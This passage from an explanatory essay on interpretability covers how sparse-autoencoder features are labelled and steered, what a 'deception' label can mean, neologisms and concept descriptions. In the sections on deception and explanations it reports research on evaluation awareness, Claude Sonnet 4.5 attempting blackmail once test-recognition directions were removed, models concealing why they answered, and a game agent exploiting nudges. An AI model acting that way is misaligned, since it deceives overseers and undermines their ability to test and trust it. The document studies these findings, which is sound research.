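Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Templeton and colleagues' main results with the public model Llama 3.1 8B and 32 public SAEs, one per layer, each with 32,768 latents. Besides the latent that responds to "coffin", they found one in layer 18 that largely fits its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, though it missed some terms, such as "crema". Without steering, the model's output gave a margarita as its favourite drink. At a steering strength of 2, the output gave coffee. At −2, the model's completion of a sentence about a part of the Swedish breakfast that grows in Brazil was "100% natural" instead of "100% Arabica coffee".

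Other labels were wrong in much the same way as the coffin latent's. A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also activated on a photographer's exposure settings, and steering it downwards suppressed the word in that context too. The "Morocco" latent activated on "morsel" and "morals". In these cases, the activation and steering results matched each other but not the label, which is good evidence that the latents track strings of letters or particular words.

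The labels did not show how activation depended on context. A latent labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone, but activated after "cup of" and "drank", even if the drink was poison. Another latent, labeled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to produce chaotic text in early layers and had little influence in late ones. Latents in layers 6, 19 and 29 all had the label "references to coffee", but they activated on different words and affected the output differently.

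Small changes in strength could produce odd results. The unsteered model's answer for its favourite sport was baseball. Raising a tennis latent at strength 1 changed the answer to soccer, and only strength 2 produced tennis. With a latent for the health effects of coffee, the answer for favourite drink was coffee at strength 5 but hot tea at strength 6, and at strength 8 the model's grammar began to break down. With a latent for "pigeons and airborne topics" raised, the model's example of a bird was the American robin at every strength tried.

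Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often steering fails. Each result is also a single short continuation. A slight shift in probabilities can change a model's answer from one sport to another, so the answer "soccer" may have little to do with the tennis latent. Measuring the probability of "tennis" over many prompts would show whether it rises steadily with the steering strength. Still, steering must work reliably to serve as a safety measure, and these failures were easy to find. The researchers conclude that predicting and controlling a model's output should take priority over interpreting its internal states.

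### Whether better labels mean better steering

High label scores would be more useful if they predicted which features steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs for three small models. They compared each SAE's labelling score with a steering score. For the steering score, another language model rated steered texts from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the labelled concept ($C$), followed the user's instruction ($I$) and were fluent ($F$):

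$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

This average is low if any of the three ratings is low, so a text that repeats "tennis" endlessly does badly.

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.30, so if we pick two SAEs at random, the one with the better labelling score also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active latents per token, but −0.22 among those with about 520, which could be due to chance.

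Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much raising them changed the model's confidence about the next token. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over the best earlier selection method, and the association between steering and labelling scores disappeared. Because they compared whole SAEs, their results don't show whether the better-labelled latents within one SAE steer better. A low steering score doesn't make a label wrong. A latent that activates at the end of a quotation may help the model predict the next word without making it write about quotations.

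### Labels drawn from a feature's effects

The usual labels come from the input, meaning the passages that activate a feature. Researchers can also derive a label from the feature's effects on the output. They raise the feature on many prompts and compute, for every token $t$ in the vocabulary,

$$\Delta_t = \text{average of } \bigl[\log p_{\text{steered}}(t) - \log p_{\text{normal}}(t)\bigr].$$

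The tokens with the highest values suggest an *output label*. Wang and colleagues' measure can help find features worth labelling this way, but it records only how much the model's confidence changes, not which words become more likely. Output labels depend on the prompts and the steering strength, and they may miss a feature that affects the text only much later or only in combination with other features.

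The case for the representation claim is much stronger if the input and output labels agree, but both may be correct even if they disagree. A latent that activates after "cup of" might make "tea" and "coffee" more likely, so its input label would be "phrases that introduce a drink" and its output label "names of drinks". Choosing only one would be like having to name the frog's visual state after either what triggers it or what the frog needs. A description that includes both is better, such as "Active after 'cup of' and 'drank'; makes names of drinks more likely."

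Some disagreements need more investigation. Ronge and colleagues cite a finding by Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic that features with labels related to discrimination can affect discrimination in the output without increasing or reducing it predictably. Three checks help in such cases:

1. Steer at strengths that occur in ordinary text. If the output label changes, discard the one from extreme strengths.
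2. Remove the feature in passages that fit the input label, and check whether the words in the output label become less likely.
3. If neither test has an effect, keep only the input label and write "activates on", since there is no evidence yet that the network uses the feature.

### What a label like "deception" can mean

Labels that name mental states are especially easy to misread. A "deception" label might make any of four claims:

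| Reading | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The text is about deception | The feature activates on stories, news and definitions of deception, whoever is speaking |
| The model represents someone as deceiving | It activates when a character lies but not when she says the same thing by mistake, and changing it alters the model's answers about who lied |
| The model is deceiving | Other evidence shows that the model has the correct information and says something false in order to mislead |
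| The feature causes deception | Raising it at ordinary strengths makes the model deceive more often, and removing it makes the model deceive less |

A feature can fit one of these readings without fitting the others. The deception feature may be active throughout a model's honest summary of a spy novel. A model might deceive someone without representing deception, just as it can flatter without a concept of sycophancy. A feature that causes deception might represent something else, such as a threat of being shut down.

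The causal reading is also easy to confuse with the others. If raising the feature makes the model write a story about a liar, the intervention has changed the topic. If the model gives wrong answers to every question, the intervention may only have damaged it. The result would be more convincing if the model gave false answers only where it had a reason to mislead and still answered the other questions correctly.

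The evidence for Ronge and colleagues' "regret, mourning, and sadness" latent is typical. The latent activated on words like "grief" and "sorrow", which makes the first reading plausible for sadness. When the researchers raised its activation, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a melancholy story. This shows that the latent can make text sadder, but not that the model was sad. To test whether the latent represents someone as sad, the researchers could use a passage in which a grieving man makes cheerful small talk.

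The same questions arise for "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Munigety describes a study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that used two copies of a Claude model. One learned to describe an activation in words, and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions pointed to evaluation awareness that the model had not stated.

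Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training did not make this rarer. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. Descriptions that repeatedly mention testing are therefore fair evidence that the model represents something about tests. They are weaker evidence that the model represents its own situation as a test, since the prompt might simply resemble one.

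Showing that this awareness changes behaviour requires an intervention. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words like "fake". This suggests that treating the situation as a test had helped prevent blackmail, but removing several directions at once might also have impaired the model's judgment in other ways.

### Beliefs and goals

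Someone who deceives believes that a claim is false and wants another person to believe it. A list of active concepts can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish what a system believes from what it wants. Chalmers therefore argues for *propositional interpretability*, which describes AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes* such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. For instance, a system that believes banks often deny loans to some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

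His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Some existing methods do part of this. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and could tell from its activations which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for a square, the network's moves suited the altered board. Jiahai Feng and colleagues recovered statements like "Greg lives in Italy" by detecting names and countries and working out which belonged together. But researchers can train such detectors only if they already know which statements are true, and Chalmers points out that it isn't obvious how to extend the detectors to goals. A model's written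 reasoning is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises a problem from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson: several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may fit all the evidence about an agent equally well. For example, a model that gives a wrong answer may believe it and want to be honest, or disbelieve it and want to deceive. If nothing determines which set is correct, a thought log depends partly on the interpreter's choices.

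Chalmers partly answers this objection by following David Lewis, who lets the interpreter use facts about a system's inner workings as well as its behaviour, whereas Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour. Researchers could check whether the model represents the right answer, and whether this representation affects what it writes. But the objection also applies to evidence about internal organisation, so these checks may rule out some interpretations and still leave several. That matters less if the remaining interpretations lead to the same predictions about what the model will do next.

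Others object that AI systems have no beliefs or desires because they have no minds. Chalmers avoids this dispute by introducing *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. But "the model is deceiving" then implies less than readers will assume. A thermostat with a faulty sensor misrepresents the temperature, but it isn't deceiving anyone. Someone who reports deception in this weaker sense should say which statement was false, how they know the model had the correct information, and what in the model's processing was aimed at misleading whoever read the statement.

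## Describing features that no ordinary word fits

Researchers can often fix a label like "deception" by finding a better word, but sometimes none exists because the network tracks a property that nobody has named. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, may be an example. In January 2020, a staff member at Foldit, an online protein-folding game, wrote that the program had improved predictions but had not directly increased anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. In a competition later that year, about two thirds of the predictions from its successor, AlphaFold2, were as accurate as laboratory measurements.

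### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Boge (2024) argues in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* that networks succeed in such cases by developing *functional concept proxies*. A proxy is something inside a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in one set of tasks, but fails to play it in some task outside that set. For example, David Bau and colleagues found units in an image-generating network that matched trees, and when they switched these units off, the network drew fewer trees. Other units added greyish-violet smudges to its pictures of bedrooms. Boge takes the smudges as a sign that the network had learned only which patterns of pixels go together, and had no concept of a bed. The smudges alone are weak evidence, since a painter with a shaking hand can still have the concept of a bed. But a proxy can make a network's predictions accurate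 without being a concept or even having content.

A proxy can also track the wrong thing. Clever Hans, a horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. It moved the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then kept nudging the virtual table so that the ball triggered the switch repeatedly. On a real pinball machine, a few strong nudges would end the game.

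Boge's *Actually Smart Hans Problem* is the opposite case. A network predicts accurately by using a property that holds across large and varied data, but researchers cannot recognise that property, so they do not know why the predictions are accurate.

The two cases can look identical at first. Suppose a network predicts from X-rays who will develop a disease, and a latent that matters for its predictions has no obvious label. It might respond to the typeface that one hospital prints on its films, or to a texture of bone that no doctor has ever noticed. Three tests help to tell these apart:

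1. **Change the source of the data.** At a hospital with a different typeface, the first kind of latent becomes useless and the second doesn't. Particle physicists face the same issue when they train networks on simulated collisions, because a network may learn the particle masses that the simulation assumes.
2. **Remove what is already known.** In 2018 Spencer Chang and colleagues reweighted simulated collision data so that a particle's mass no longer carried any information. In one simulated theory, this reduced their network to guessing. In another, the network still did somewhat better than chance until they also removed the information about the angles at which electrons and positrons scattered. A researcher who had thought only of mass would have been left with an unexplained success, and the explanation would have been real physics.
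3. **Change the suspected property alone.** If editing the typeface changes the prediction and editing the bone doesn't, the network is a Clever Hans.

Showing that a network is easy to fool is less informative. Adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda made one well-known classifier call it a gibbon, which suggests that the classifier doesn't recognise pandas the way people do. But Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that features this fragile can still predict well across a wide range of ordinary images. And passing the first test is never conclusive, because every hospital in the sample might share an artefact.

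### A new word

When a real property has no name, we can invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend this even where an existing word seems to fit. In 2017 OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt et al. would call the property $\text{sentiment}_M$, with $M$ for machine, to remind readers that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

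They also teach new words to models. They add a word $w$ to the vocabulary, put it in prompts, and train only its embedding $E_w$:

$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt containing the word, $y_c$ is a response that fits the intended meaning, and $y_r$ is one that doesn't. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low if the model prefers $y_c$. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before when the word is absent.

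In one experiment, the new word, $\text{good}_M$, stood for the model's own standard of quality. Google's Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst ones. When they asked for "extremely $\text{good}_M$" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" answers. When they asked for an "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" answer about how to make tiramisu, the model refused to give a recipe. The researchers learned from the word that Gemma often ranks refusals lowest.

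The follow-up paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model can explain such a word. The team trained new words for seven known properties, such as flattery or brevity, and asked Gemma what each word meant. They then replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation and measured whether the answers changed in the same way, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*. On average, the new words moved the answers 92% of the way from Gemma's normal behaviour to that of the training examples. Longer explanations, summarised by another model from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, reached 83%, and the best single synonyms reached 39%.

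A word can pass plug-in evaluation even if people would not understand it as a label. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Google's larger model Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because a person who read it as a label would have no idea that it meant "brief".

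The synonyms may also partly reflect the embeddings that training started from. One word was supposed to make Gemma overuse "like", but its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none of them closed more than 5% of the gap. The researchers had started this word's embedding from that of "single", which is probably where the synonyms came from.

Most of the properties in these experiments already had names. The closest to a machine's own category was "more probable according to Gemini". A new word for it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt with five examples. People can understand that definition, but they can't apply it by reading an answer. Only models learned the new words, so the experiments didn't test how well people could learn them.

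### Teaching by examples

People can learn a category from examples without having a word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with some of the world's best chess players. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that went with a plan, meaning a deliberate sequence of moves. They kept a direction only if another program could learn the plan from examples, and if the direction carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. Then they chose chess positions that illustrated each plan and gave them to four grandmasters in three phases:

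1. The player chose a move in four positions for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same positions along with AlphaZero's move and its calculations.
3. The player chose a move in new positions for the same concepts.

The study reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
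| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the players improved from 25% to 46%. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further, to a square where Black would want to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the good square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. The grandmaster called this clever. On that concept, the grandmaster improved from none of four positions to two of four.

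These are small numbers, and the fourth player's gain is a single position. The new positions might have been easier, or the players might have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions between the two tests would help separate these explanations. An answer counted as correct only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but decided against it.

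Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson but not in another afterwards. Any four examples fit many different rules, so a teacher can't be sure which rule the student has learned. For a latent in a language model, a researcher could publish a set of passages, including borderline ones, and ask readers to sort new passages. If their sorting matches the latent's activations, they have learned the category. But each new reader has to go through the lesson, and most won't be able to learn properties that only experts can learn.

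### Descriptions written by trained models

A model trained to describe activations can write a whole paragraph about one instead of a single word. The models that Li and colleagues trained to describe latents could also describe complete activations, which had no stored labels. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own activations predicted how strongly those activations would match other text, with an average correlation of 0.50. Copying the label of the most similar latent gave 0.39, and descriptions by Qwen3 8B, a model from another family, gave only 0.21. The researchers think that a model has privileged access to its own workings. However, the older Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1's activations almost as well as Llama 3.1 did, so the advantage may come from having similar activations.

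Because these models learned from existing labels, they will probably produce the nearest familiar phrase when a latent tracks something that no label in the training data describes.

*Natural language autoencoders*, the paired models that Kit Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to look for unstated evaluation awareness, avoid this because nobody supplies any labels. The researchers train the copy that writes a description $z$ of an activation $\mathbf{h}$ together with the reconstructor $R$, to minimise

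$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z)\rVert^2\right].$$

According to Munigety, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models. The descriptions were readable, although the loss doesn't reward readability. They can also mention properties that researchers did not think to look for.

The loss doesn't reward truth either, so a false description can still help to reconstruct an activation. For example, "a formal complaint about a late train" might help to reconstruct the activation for a letter about a delayed flight. This may be why false details persisted despite further training. The two copies might also come to rely on wording that means something different to people, as "lack" does. One could check for this by paraphrasing a description before giving it to the reconstructor. If the reconstruction gets much worse, it relied on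 more than what a person would understand from the description.

There is good evidence against relying on a model's answer when it is asked in conversation why it did something, although asking is simpler. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth in 6.4%.

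### Numbers without a name

Researchers can also describe a feature mathematically and leave it unnamed. In 2020 Raban Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's future position from its past positions. All the information had to pass through three units in the middle of the network. After training, one unit's activation followed the damping constant, another's followed the spring constant, and the third was hardly active. A graph of these activations describes the units more precisely than a word could.

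But as Boge points out, the graph was easy to draw only because physicists already knew which quantities to plot. For an unknown property, the numbers identify the feature but don't show readers what it represents. Anyone with the same model can still use the numbers to find the direction again, measure it and steer with it, but they are meaningless in another model. The same is true of a circle or a curved surface whose points have no names.

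A compromise is to describe an unfamiliar feature by its relations to familiar ones. Schut and colleagues drew graphs linking AlphaZero's concepts to ones that people had labelled. The concept with the bishop was strongly linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The one that the grandmaster failed to learn was linked positively to active rooks and negatively to king safety. A chess player can infer from this that the plan involves accepting some danger to the king, but not which moves to play.

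### Whether networks and people converge

This effort would be unnecessary if networks ended up with the same categories as people. In arguing for new words, Hewitt and colleagues consider the view that networks will do so as they grow. Its supporters can point out that a few years ago models could barely write a paragraph and now they write good poetry and code, so the overlap with human understanding seems to be increasing.

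That overlap is weak evidence in language models, because they learned from text that people wrote. AlphaZero provides better evidence. It learned chess only by playing against itself, yet Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that its activations encoded many human chess concepts. SciNet likewise arrived at the constants that physicists use without being given any physical concepts. When different learners face the same problem, the problem itself may lead them towards the same categories.

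There are two reasons not to rely on this. McGrath and colleagues mostly tested for concepts that people already had, and that kind of search can't show how many other concepts a network has. A pendulum is also an unusually simple case, since its motion depends on just a few quantities, while there are far more ways to divide up what people write about.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap will widen as machines surpass people. Better performance alone wouldn't necessarily widen it, since a chess program might win by calculating further with the same concepts. In the grandmaster study, most of AlphaZero's ideas consisted of familiar elements, such as space, active pieces and king safety, but AlphaZero prioritized them differently. If this is typical, a familiar word is a reasonable first guess for a feature, but it may give the wrong idea of when the feature matters.

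### A form for reporting a label

Whichever kind of description researchers choose, they should report seven things so that readers can see what supports it: the unit, the data and range tested, precision and recall, the baseline, the causal evidence, which of the three claims they are making, and known exceptions. They should also set the standard for success before they run the tests, as in Munigety's procedure.

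Causal evidence also needs a baseline, such as directions fitted to scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model that predicted almost perfectly which option the fictitious expert had named. Changing activations along it affected the model's explanation more than changing them along a comparable random direction. However, directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on what the direction represented, and the comparison with a random direction wasn't enough to show that the model used this information. Researchers should also check that the real and control interventions change the activations by similar amounts.

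Consider an invented latent that a labelling model has named "deception". Each test changes the wording:

| Test | Result | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 20 strongest passages | 18 are about lies or fraud | "Deception" |
| Read 200 active passages from the full range | Only 62 are about deception; many others are about secrets and surprise parties | "Someone is hiding something from someone else" |
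| Try near misses | Active when a man simply hasn't heard the news; mostly inactive on lies that fool nobody | "One person knows something that another doesn't" |
| Remove the latent | The model gets worse at saying who knows what | The same, plus "used to answer questions about who knows what" |

No single English word has this meaning. A team that often discusses the latent could invent one, as long as it links the word to the full entry. Someone who had used the latent under its first name to detect lies would have received alarms about surprise parties and missed most of the lies that fool nobody. The completed form might look like this:

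| Point | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | One person in the text knows something that another doesn't (formerly "deception") |
| Unit | Latent 20,417 of an SAE with 65,536 latents, layer 18; close matches in three of four SAEs with other seeds |
| Data and range | English news and fiction, all activation strengths; not tested on conversations with users or in other languages |
| Precision and recall | Fits 170 of 200 random activations (85%); active on 108 of 150 passages that fit the label (72%) |
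| Baseline | Detection score 0.91; 3 of 200 latents from a frozen-encoder SAE scored as high (p = 0.02) |
| Causal evidence | Removing it lowers accuracy on "Does Anna know where the keys are?" from 90% to 74%; removing other latents, with changes of the same size, lowers it to 88%. Raising it to ordinary strengths doesn't make the model's own answers false more often |
| Claim | Response claim for English news and fiction; representation claim for short stories only. No concept claim, because nobody has tested new combinations. No claim that the model is deceiving anyone |
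| Known exceptions | Active on "secret ingredient"; often inactive when a whole group, such as the voters, lacks the information |
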